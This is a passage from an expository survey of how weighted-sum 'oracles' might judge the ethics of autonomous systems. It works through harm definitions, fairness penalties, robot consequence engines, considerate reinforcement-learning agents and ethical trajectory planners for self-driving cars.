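Suppose a restaurant bill is $100 and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. A 20% tip is customary, so the default utility d is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, measured from the $5 she could have left because she couldn't have left $20. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, though the waiter would be best off with all $30. An oracle that minimises harm would therefore pass a $20 tip, while one that maximises the waiter's utility would score it $10 below the best outcome.

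In the organ case, let life be worth 1 and death 0. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health. Their result follows only if this means that each illness runs its course, so that Billy's default is 1 and each patient's is 0. Taking Billy's organs then does 1 unit of harm. Letting him go is the least harmful action because it does none, since the patients who die don't fall below their default of 0.

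The result depends on giving Billy and the patients different defaults. If everyone's default were 1, leaving Billy alone would do 5 units of harm, because a failure to act can be a cause under this definition. A tester would probably want the patients to have that higher default if the hospital were withholding a cheap drug from them. The default therefore reflects a view about what the patients are entitled to, which in this case doesn't include Billy's organs.

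The choice of default can also reverse the verdict in the example of the ambulance, the parked car and the cyclist. If everybody's default is 0, the harms equal the losses in the original table, and mounting the kerb is the ideal. But a manufacturer might argue that ambulances often get stuck in traffic and set the sick person's default at −20. Holding the lane then does no harm and becomes the ideal.

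In a companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) regard disagreement about the default as a feature of their definition. In one of their cases, a system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened if a person had read the scan, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about the default, but doesn't determine which is right.

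A last example from *Quantifying Harm* compares a safe treatment with a risky one. Medication keeps a patient stable, at a utility of 0.5. Surgery has a 90% chance of curing the patient (1) and a 10% chance of killing them (0), so its expected utility is higher, at 0.9. If the default is full health, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for medication and 0.05 for surgery. (The paper puts these at 0.5 and 0.1, which leaves the ranking the same.) If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05. Minimising expected harm then favours the safe option that is good enough, much as a satisficing rule would.

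### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare each outcome with what a default action would have led to, and count only the cases where the default action would have been better:

h = expected value of max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action)

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so they score the same on a sum of effects. Yet the researchers say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

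| | Survival rate | Harm: Richens and colleagues | Harm: Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default action. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.10.

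Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of being cured and consider all the alternatives, including the other treatment. They count every death under treatment 2 as harm, because the treatment killed the patient before the disease could, for a total harm of 0.20. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die of the disease. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so choosing treatment 1 caused a harm of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The other 4% of patients would have died whatever the doctor did.

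Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, doctors who treat nobody harm nobody, and therefore do better than doctors who use treatment 2. That is true if harm is all that matters, but Richens and colleagues maximise U − λh, where λ (lambda) measures how strongly the agent avoids harm. Treating nobody scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treating nobody scores higher only if λ is above 3.

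Richens and colleagues answer that the right default depends on the question. To test whether a drug is harmful, researchers normally compare it with a placebo. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor does nothing, the comparison should be with treatment 1. On their figures, doing nothing then has a harm of 0.30, because half of untreated patients die and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those. They think the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful. Under that definition, a doctor who gives treatment 1 does count as harming patients who die when only a different drug would have saved them.

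Another objection is to its account of causation, which allows some facts to stay fixed while the action changes. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, the rescue would have worked, so on this account the officer harmed the soldier, though most people would say the officer made no difference.

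Holding facts fixed helps in other cases. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just as rebels are about to kill everyone in it. A simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise shows no harm. Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by measuring only the harm that follows causal paths the analyst has to choose.

They call an action strictly harmful if an alternative has at least the same expected utility and less expected harm, which makes treatment 2 strictly harmful. They prove that if the person's utility depends to some degree on the outcome, any objective based only on the context, the action and the outcome will favour a strictly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. This includes the oracle's weighted sum. A tester could add a penalty for treatment 2, but no such penalty would be right in all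 circumstances. The proof matters only to testers who accept that harm means being worse off than under the default action.

Reducing harm may require giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of trial data to compare doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the dose that had the greatest average effect, some lower doses reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. These figures were calculated from a fitted model, with a dose of zero as the default, and nobody tried the doses on patients.

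This kind of harm is hard to estimate outside a simulator. A tester can't tell from survival rates alone which patients who died after treatment would have lived without it, since no patient is both treated and untreated. In a simulator, the tester can replay a scene with the same random events and change only the car's action.

### Giving small risks more or less than their due

To combine harms across uncertain circumstances, Beckers and colleagues allow a weighting function, π (pi), to replace each probability p with π(p):

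weighted expected harm = π(p₁) × harm₁ + π(p₂) × harm₂ + …

Each term in the sum represents one set of circumstances. If π(p) equals p, the sum is ordinary expected harm. For example, a self-driving car can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the car should slow down. Most people in the example prefer the faster car even when they know the risks. If π rounds a chance of one in two million down to 0, the harm of driving at the limit falls to 0, and the faster car becomes the less harmful choice.

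Beckers and colleagues use the same idea to answer Norcross. The headaches seem worse than the risks when the risks come from driving to a pharmacy, which people do so often that they treat the danger as zero. The risks seem worse than one death when they come from a poisonous gas, which is new and frightening, so people exaggerate the danger. On this view, the two comparisons involve different risks, so they don't form a cycle.

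With the invented values from before, rounding the driving risk to zero makes the harm of driving zero. If people treat the gas as ten times more dangerous than it is, its harm rises from 5 million to 50 million. The order from worst to least bad is now gas, headaches, one death, driving. This removes the cycle, but five million headaches still rank as worse than one death. Weighting probabilities can't change that, because both are certain.

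Rounding small risks to zero is plausible as a description of how people react, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a car passes a test. Over a billion trips, the faster car would kill about 1,000 people and the slower one about 500, and rounding would hide that difference. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may reasonably accept more risk from activities they value as part of normal life, and leave policymakers to balance this against the actual probabilities. If a tester accepts this suggestion, giving the faster journey a higher value would be clearer than rounding its risk to zero.

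The formula's result also depends on how finely the tester divides up the circumstances. The tester could list a one-in-a-thousand danger as a single entry, or as a thousand entries of one in a million, each for a slightly different position of the same pedestrian. If π rounds one in a million down to zero, the second list gives the danger no weight.

### When one group bears the harm

*Quantifying Harm* also describes two policies that a plain sum can't distinguish. Each policy does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One picks the people at random, while the other takes them all from a single identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. The total harm is 1,000 units either way, but most people would judge the policies very differently.

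Beckers and colleagues propose listing in advance the groups that a policy must not burden disproportionately. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than β (beta), they add a penalty α (alpha) to the total harm. They give no values, so this example assumes a listed group of 5,000 people, a β of 0.05 and an α of 500.

| Policy | Group's average harm | Everyone's average harm | Difference | Total with penalty |
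|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 people from the group | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1,500 |

The oracle now scores the random policy 500 points higher. It would also score a policy that harmed 1,400 people at random above one that harmed 1,000 from the group, so α is the number of extra people the tester would let a policy harm to avoid concentrating harm on a group. If the tolerance is 500 or more, the penalty can't turn a pass into a fail in a choice between the first two policies.

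The penalty is either zero or the full 500 points. If 300 of a policy's 1,000 victims come from the group, the group's average is 0.06, exactly β above everyone's, and there is no penalty. With 301 victims from the group, the penalty is 500 points, and it would be the same with all 1,000. A penalty that grew with the difference between the two averages would avoid this jump. The penalty also depends on the group's size. If all 1,000 victims came from a group of 50,000, the group's average would be only 0.02 and there would be no penalty.

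Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people, which would protect individuals like Billy. The tester then has to use expected harm, which is 0.01 for everybody before a random draw, so no set has a higher average than another. If the tester used actual harm after the draw, any five victims would form a set with an average harm of 1, and even a fair lottery would incur the penalty.

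They also regard Norcross's single death as harm concentrated on a group of one. The penalty can then make the death count as worse than five million headaches, but for any fixed α, enough headaches will still outweigh it. With α at 20 million, the death counts as 21 million points of harm, the same as 10.5 million headaches.

### Rules that replace the sum

Other critics replace the sum itself. Some driving software mixes several of the alternatives, but they are easier to assess one at a time.

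In this invented scene, an ambulance is again behind the car. If the car holds its lane, the person in the ambulance loses 30 points. If it moves into the cycle lane, four cyclists fall off and lose 8 each. If it stops across a junction, 200 drivers each lose 0.25 from the delay. Some of the rules also depend on how well off people are at the start, so the person in the ambulance starts at 40, the cyclists at 70 and the drivers at 80. Every weight is 1, so the weighted sum adds up the effects. For the other rules, let bᵢ be party i's starting level and uᵢ the effect on them.

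- **Maximin:** Obj = the lowest value of bᵢ + uᵢ.
- **Priority to the worse off:** Obj = f(b₁ + u₁) + … + f(bₙ + uₙ), where f rises ever more slowly as people become better off. The square root is one such function.
- **Limited aggregation:** Obj = the sum of only those effects that are at least r times as large as the largest loss anybody faces under any option. In this example, r is a quarter.

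| Rule | Hold the lane | Use the cycle lane | Block the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −30 | −32 | −50 |
| Maximin | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Priority (change from the start) | −3.16 | −1.97 | −2.80 |
| Limited aggregation | −30 | −32 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 6, the car passes the weighted-sum test if it holds its lane or uses the cycle lane, and fails if it blocks the junction.

Under maximin, the car fails if it holds the lane, with a gap of 30, and passes if it makes either of the other manoeuvres. Those two rank equally because the person in the ambulance is the worst off in both cases, at 40. A common extension, leximin, breaks ties by comparing how the next worst-off person fares. Knocking over the cyclists would leave them at 62, so leximin favours blocking the junction. Because maximin ignores the size of a loss, it would rank holding the lane below knocking over four cyclists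 even if the delay took only 0.1 points from the person in the ambulance.

The priority rule makes using the cycle lane the ideal, because a loss counts for more when the person was already badly off. The units have changed, so the tester needs a new tolerance. Taking 6 points from one cyclist reduces the square root of their welfare by 0.37. With that as the tolerance, the car fails if it takes either of the other options. But this rule still lets small losses add up, so it would favour leaving Jones in the transmitter room if the television audience were large enough. The weighted sum ranks blocking the junction below holding the lane once there are more than 120 drivers, and the priority rule does so at 227.

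Another objection to priority concerns choices that affect only one person. A treatment has an even chance of leaving someone at 20 or at 61, and without it they stay at 40. The treatment's average result, 40.5, is slightly better for them. But its average square root is 6.14, compared with 6.32 for staying at 40, so the rule ranks offering the treatment below withholding it. The gap of 0.18 is within the tolerance of 0.37, so a doctor who offered the treatment would still pass, but there is no worse-off person whose claims could justify the ranking. Defenders can reply that the rule guards against the worse result, but that is a reason based on risk rather than on fairness between people.

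Limited aggregation comes closest to Scanlon's view of the Jones case. The largest loss in the scene is 30, so only losses of at least 7.5 count. The cyclists' losses of 8 qualify and the drivers' smaller losses don't, so blocking the junction is the ideal action and both alternatives fail. The rule would free Jones however large the audience was. It would still allow four cyclists to outweigh one sick person, which maximin would not.

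The cutoff produces odd results of its own. If the drivers each lost 7.4 points, 200 of them would still count for nothing, but at 7.5 they would count for 1,500. The verdict also depends on which options the tester lists. Suppose the car could instead delay eleven pedestrians, who would lose 3 points each. If the only other option is using the cycle lane, the largest loss is 8 and the pedestrians' losses count. Delaying them totals −33 and using the cycle lane totals −32, so the cycle lane is better. If the tester adds holding the lane to the list, the cutoff rises above the pedestrians' losses and delaying them becomes the ideal.

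The tester could prevent this by comparing the options only in pairs, but then each option is worse than one of the others, and the oracle has no ideal. Holding the lane is better than using the cycle lane (30 against 32), using the cycle lane is better than delaying the pedestrians (32 against 33), and delaying the pedestrians is better than holding the lane, because losses of 3 don't count against a loss of 30. The car is then in the same position as Norcross's trolley driver.

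## Simulation experiments with robots, game-like worlds and cars

Several groups have built weighted sums into machines and measured how the machines behaved. In most of these experiments, the agent uses the sum to choose its own actions, whereas the King's oracle would use it to judge another agent's actions. The results are still relevant to the oracle because the agent, like a tester, has to predict effects, set weights and compare parties.

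### Robots that simulate each action first

A consequence engine is a component that simulates every action available to a robot, predicts what will happen to each party, and removes the options with the worse predictions before the robot acts. Winfield, Blum and Liu built one in 2014 for e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) describe that experiment and rebuild the engine in a form they can check by proof. Both studies are small and now mainly of historical interest, but they show clearly how a sum differs from a strict order of priority.

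In the 2014 experiment, an e-puck robot drove towards a target near a hole. Other e-pucks played humans walking towards the hole. The first robot could save a "human" by driving at it, because the "human's" built-in collision avoidance would then turn it aside. The proposed scores for each party were 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. If all the robot's actions left the human equally safe, the robot could take any of them. Otherwise it took the action that was least bad for the human.

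With one human, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended on noise and on which human moved first. The failures therefore include both poor choices and rescues that no robot could have made in time. To separate them, an oracle would need the number of humans the robot could have saved in each run, which is the problem of finding the ideal.

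The e-pucks chose actions by a single weighted sum of progress towards the target, danger to the robot, danger to the humans and distance from them. Dennis and colleagues replaced this sum with a strict order that puts humans before robots. Their engine adds up the harm scores of all the humans under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then does the same with the robots' scores for the remaining actions, so it never accepts more total harm to humans to reduce harm to robots.

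Dennis and colleagues remark that a sum with suitable weights can produce the same behaviour as the strict order. This is true in their experiment, but only because the number of robots is limited. Suppose the engine minimises W·H + R, where H is the humans' total score, R is the robots' total and W is the weight on humans. The sum matches the strict order only if the option with the lower H has the lower sum, whatever happens to the robots.

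If each party suffers at most one of the listed outcomes, H is 0, 4 or 10 for a single human, so actions with different outcomes for the human differ by at least 4 in H. With m robots, R can differ by as much as 10m. To reproduce the strict order, the weight must therefore satisfy 4W > 10m, or W > 2.5m. A weight of 100 does this for up to 39 robots. With 40 there can be a tie, and with 41 the engine will let a human suffer a collision to keep all the robots out of the hole.

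With two or more humans, the smallest difference in H falls to 2, because two collisions score 8 and one fall scores 10. W then has to exceed 5m. This bound holds for any number of humans, because every total is even and the difference can't fall below 2. But if a human's harm could take any value, including 0.001 for a slight fright, no weight would reproduce the strict order, even for a single robot.

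A tester may not want the strict order anyway, because under it, sparing one human a bump justifies sacrificing any number of robots. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't express an exception in their language for a robot that has to come too close to a human to avoid its own destruction. Setting W to a modest 1.25 allows one. A collision between the robot and a human then scores 9 (5 for the human and 4 for the robot), so the robot will accept a collision to avoid falling into the hole, which scores 10. But it won't save itself by letting the human fall in, which scores 12.5.

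To verify the engine, Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system. The physical arena had too many states for this, so they replaced it with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could move to any square.

The checker proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. It did prove the weaker property that a human did not fall in if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a clear path to them. A second checker, which calculates probabilities, found that one human never fell in and that the other did in 71.9% of cases.

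The second human fared so badly because the robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its target, before it could detect that anyone was in danger. From there the hole blocked its way. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it rejected none of the individual moves. An oracle that adds up the effects of a whole run could fail the robot if a different first move would have kept both humans within reach.

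Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid, giving it four abstract actions and every possible combination of predicted outcomes. They proved that if the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole, every other action would do so too. The proof shows that the engine follows its order of priorities, but not that the order is right or that the simulator predicts falls correctly.

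### How much one agent counts for another

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, varied the weights themselves. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Their agent's reward includes the rewards of the others around it:

r = α₁·r₁ + α₂·r₂ + … + αₙ·rₙ

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward and r₂ to rₙ are the other agents' rewards, or their expected values if the agent is unsure what the others want. Each α (alpha) is a "caring coefficient", which serves the same purpose as a weight in the oracle.

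One experiment used Craft World, a grid game modelled on Minecraft. Two agents must each make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. An agent loses 1 point per time step. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can't finish and loses another 100 points. The second agent follows fixed rules, while the first learns its behaviour under various values of α₂, with α₁ set to 1.

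| Coefficient for the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The two thresholds follow from the rewards. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. If the first agent waits for the second to finish, it loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so waiting is worthwhile only if α₂ exceeds 1. Every coefficient above 0.011 gives the same total because the first agent has no reason to change its behaviour between the thresholds, and crossing the upper one only moves 8 points from one agent to the other.

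An oracle would be similarly insensitive to the second agent's weight, α₂. For any α₂ from 0.25 to 1.75, an oracle with a tolerance of 6 points would pass both ways of sharing the key and fail the agent that walked off with it. Two testers could therefore choose weights in that range that differ by a factor of seven and still reach the same three verdicts.

This robustness comes partly from the 100-point penalty, which the designers chose. If they had set it at 15, returning the key would have gained the second agent only 5 points, and the first threshold would have been 0.2. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn more generally that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales. The coefficients could in principle correct for this, but the researchers say suitable values may be hard to determine. If the second agent's rewards were all multiplied by ten, the thresholds would fall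 to about 0.0011 and 0.1. A first agent with α₂ at 0.5 would then wait for its turn, even though its coefficient and the rest of the game were unchanged.

In another version of the game, too high a coefficient can also reduce the agents' combined reward, which is highest at intermediate values. The second agent arrives after the first has left, and the first can carry extra materials to the factory for it but loses 12 points by doing so. With a high enough coefficient, the first agent carries them even though the second could have fetched them itself and lost 12 points or fewer.

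In a smaller example, three agents walk to an exit, and the second agent's garden is on the shortest route. The owner loses 20 points each time somebody walks through it. The first agent walks through the garden when the coefficient for the owner is 0 and around it when the coefficient is 1. At 10, it spends 50 points on a fence to keep the third agent out too. The fence saves the owner 20 points, so with equal weights it causes a net loss of at least 30 points.

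An agent's behaviour depends on the rule for combining rewards as well as on the coefficients. In one game, an agent has to leave a doll for the others to find. If its reward counts the average effect on the others, the agent puts the doll near most of them. If the reward counts the worst case, the agent places the doll to shorten the longest walk. If the reward penalises making others worse off than at the start but gives no credit for helping, the agent leaves the doll where it was.

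Some of these rewards count the effects on others only when the agent finishes its task. An agent that expects to leave others worse off may then get the most reward by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the agent gets a negative reward at every step and future rewards aren't discounted. A tester who scores side effects only on completed tasks could create the same incentive.

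### A car that shares out risk

Grid games have a handful of possible policies and known rewards, but a car has to estimate several times a second who might get hurt. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user. It rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, scores the rest for risk, comfort and progress, follows the best one for a single time step, and starts again. If no path is acceptable, it considers only risk.

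The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the person's velocity changes. For party A in a collision with party B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a car of 1,500 kg at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bike and is crossing at 5 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.6.

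An S-shaped curve then converts Δv and the area of impact into harm, defined as the probability of a serious injury or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. Their model leaves out age, gender and property damage, and they deliberately didn't rank death against lifelong disability.

Used as the oracle's measure of effects, this has two gaps. It puts a death and a serious injury that heals in the same category. It also counts only collisions, so in the running example the planner would assign no harm to blocking the ambulance, even though the delay harms the person inside.

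The risk score is itself a weighted sum, with terms for three ways of distributing risk:

- The average risk over all road users, which corresponds to the oracle's sum with equal weights.
- The average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which penalises inequality.
- The greatest harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. This is a version of maximin.

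The planner also subtracts part of the risk to anyone responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. In effect, this gives them a lower weight, though never zero. Heavy vehicles also get a small reduction because of the danger they pose to others.

Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their tests, but equal weights don't give terms equal influence when their scales differ. Average risks are usually tiny. A greatest possible harm of 0.6 would far outweigh them with the exponent γ at 1, but with γ at 10 it contributes only 0.006, so the exponent acts as another weight.

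The inequality term can also reward harm that helps nobody. In this invented example, two paths differ only in the risk to one road user, and the maximin term is the same for both.

| Path | Risks to three road users, per thousand | Average risk | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 10 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The planner ranks path 2 above path 1, even though path 2 quadruples one person's risk and makes nobody safer. A tester could catch this with the check for needless harm.

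Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. For each type of road user, they examined the 100 highest risks. These were about as high for the car itself as under the selfish planner, but clearly lower for other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the greatest risks because a collision hurts them more.

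The simulated collisions give weaker support, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The ethical planner's clearest advantage is therefore in its own risk estimates, which it was designed to minimise. The simulated traffic followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the tests.

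When the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, the Technical University of Munich announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The paper also started a debate, which included a published comment, Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). One criticism in that debate was that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose one another in certain scenes.

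### Newer planners: whose risk, and how much

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report that criticism and add their own. They argue that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view, although two road users in the same encounter can face different risks. One may suffer more in a crash, or may know less about what the other will do, like a driver with an automated car in the blind spot. According to the paper, the planner accounts for neither difference. That is too strong a claim about crash harm, because the planner's harm model gives a cyclist and a car very different values. The criticism about knowledge is plausible, since the planner predicts what other road users will do but not what they expect the car to do.

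Their own planner can minimise any of three sums, and they correspond to three choices of weights:

| Planner | Weight on risk to the car | Weight on risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 1 | 0 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| Collective | ½ | ½ |

The simulations covered 683 scenes of junctions, merging traffic and motorways. Each scene ran once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two, at low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty about what the car would do next. The collective planner reduced the risk (discounted expected severity of collision) for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, but raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%.

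The altruistic planner had the highest combined risk. It put the car in much more danger but did not consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did. At T-junctions with high uncertainty, the altruistic car also covered 11% less distance than the egoistic one, while the collective car covered about 1% less at every level of uncertainty. As in Craft World, most of the benefit to others came from giving them some weight, and giving the agent itself no weight made the overall result worse.

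The experiment's limits favour the collective planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues measured success by the same estimates that the planner minimised. They set the levels of uncertainty by hand because there are hardly any good models of what other drivers expect, and the other vehicles in the simulation didn't react to the car. Their simplified severity model also made the two sides' risks more alike, so real differences could be larger than the simulated ones.

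A further approach turns the risk to others into a limit. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a driving agent by reinforcement learning to make good progress while keeping its accumulated ethical risk within a budget, η (eta). They take their risk measure from the Munich planner. If J is the reward for driving well and D the accumulated risk, the agent maximises

J − λ·(D − η)

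and the training procedure adjusts λ (lambda) as it goes. When the agent exceeds the budget, λ rises and risk counts for more. When the agent is well within it, λ falls. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable amount of risk, and the exchange rate between risk and progress follows from it.

People may find a risk budget easier to discuss than an exchange rate. But a car will fail any test with an absolute threshold when all its options are dangerous, and a budget for total risk doesn't limit how much of that risk falls on one person.

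Li and Okhrin trained and tested the agent on recordings of real traffic, replaying rare dangerous moments more often so that it would learn from them. They report lower ethical risk than the methods they compared it with, without a loss of driving performance. However, their system took the future paths of pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings and added random noise, instead of predicting their movements from what the car had seen. A car on the road has no record of the future, so its estimates of the risk to these people would be worse.

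### Learning the objective from human raters

In all these systems, researchers write down the objective. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried to learn it from people's choices instead. Their program takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses whether to keep course, swerve left or swerve right.

Raters saw pairs of driving sequences and picked the more ethical one in each pair. A reward model then learned to give each sequence a score, so that the probability of preferring A to B is

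1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The program learned to maximise a weighted sum of this learned reward (weight 0.7) and a fixed safety reward (weight 0.3).

The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that defines the right answer in each. The codebook's utilitarian answer is the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. In effect this is a consequentialist oracle with a tolerance of zero and equal weights for pedestrians. After training with human feedback, the program agreed with the codebook in only 42.5% of test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained it directly on a reward they had designed, its accuracy reached a peak of 90.3%. (They also trained a "Kantian" version, but its codebook answer was always to keep going straight, so it served only to check that the training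 worked.)

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusions of Mbrice and colleagues that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the program faithfully learned human ethics as people practise it. There were only two raters, as the researchers acknowledge. The program trained on their choices sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left was the correct answer in half of the scenarios. A moral preference would explain this only if the scenarios treated the two sides of the road differently. In a caption, the researchers also attribute the result to a reward model that overfitted to noise in the raters' choices, which is a failure of learning.

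The two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable either. The test set had 40 scenarios, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%. The codebook is also an odd standard for detecting self-sacrifice, because an answer that counts only pedestrians gives the car's passengers a weight of zero. The experiment shows a practical risk for any tester who learns weights from people. A model trained on a few raters can differ greatly from the intended standard, and the tester can't tell from its score alone whether the raters or the training caused the difference.

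### Checking a car without an ideal

Tang and colleagues avoid most of this work by using metamorphic relations. They take principles from sources such as the Moral Machine survey and the German ethics code, and turn each into a condition on the car's behaviour. Each condition requires few assumptions compared with the weighted sum.

| Scene | Requirement | What it assumes about weights |
|---|---|---|
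| Two scenes that differ only in a trait such as age or gender | The car drives the same way in both | The trait makes no difference |
| A human and a pet | P(hit the human) < P(hit the pet) | The human's loss counts for more |
| Fewer people in lane 1 than in lane 2 | Casualties are no more than the number in lane 1 | People who are alike in other respects count equally |
| People in lane 1 are breaking traffic rules and people in lane 2 aren't | P(hit somebody in lane 1) > P(hit somebody in lane 2) | Rule-breakers count for less |

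None of these relations requires testers to assign anyone a numerical weight. They can use the same relation whether they think a human counts ten times or a thousand times as much as a dog. They also don't have to search for the best manoeuvre, since the relations refer only to what the car did. The testing program changes one feature of a scene at a time, such as a pedestrian's gender, runs both versions in the simulator and records any relation that fails.

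Besides the case where the car hit a person instead of a boar, Tang and colleagues report one with a woman on the crossing ahead and a girl in the lane to the left. Starting at 100 km/h, the car tended to spare the woman and hit the girl. The researchers treat this as unfair to children. But one arrangement can't separate a preference for sparing adults from a tendency to swerve left, so a tester would have to swap the two pedestrians. If the car then hit the woman, now in the left lane, it would be driving the same way in both scenes, as the fairness relation requires.

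Even if the swap confirmed the bias, the cause might be a failure of detection rather than a choice. Tang and colleagues cite research in which the vision systems of self-driving cars failed to detect children at a rate 20.14% higher than adults, and a car can't take into account a child it hasn't detected. The relation would reveal the fault in either case, which is useful for a black-box test, but engineers would have to look inside the system to find what to repair.

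As written, the relations can also count good behaviour as a failure. The rules about pets and traffic lights require one probability to be strictly higher than the other, so a car that never hits anyone violates both rules because all its probabilities are 0. These two rules make sense only in scenes where a collision is certain. The fairness relation fails a car that slows down more for a child than for an adult, even if the extra caution harms nobody.

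Bad behaviour can also satisfy the relations. A car that always drives straight ahead satisfies the fairness relation because it treats everyone alike. If one lane holds one person and the other holds five, a car that hits the one person satisfies the relation about numbers, even if it could have stopped on an empty verge and hit nobody. Only a comparison with the better option would reveal this failure. The relations also lack a common measure for different kinds of harm, so they cannot be used to judge whether two broken legs are worse than one death, or whether scraping a door is justified to avoid delaying an ambulance.

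A tester could check some relations implied by the weighted sum without knowing the weights. For example, if a car mounts the kerb rather than squeeze past a cyclist, the tester can add a second cyclist beside the first. This makes squeezing past worse and leaves the other options unchanged. If mounting the kerb was the ideal before, it still is, whatever positive weights the car uses. A car that now squeezes past both cyclists can't have chosen the ideal in both scenes, although it might have stayed within the tolerance in each.

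## Where weights come from: surveys, elicitation and official rules

A tester who wants to use the full weighted sum, instead of relations that hold for any positive weights, needs specific weights. Each weight sets how much one party's losses count relative to everybody else's. Surveys, official rules, health statistics and research on animals all contain figures that look like weights. Some of these measure something else, such as how many people favour one side, and can't be used in the sum as they are.

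### Votes on who should be spared

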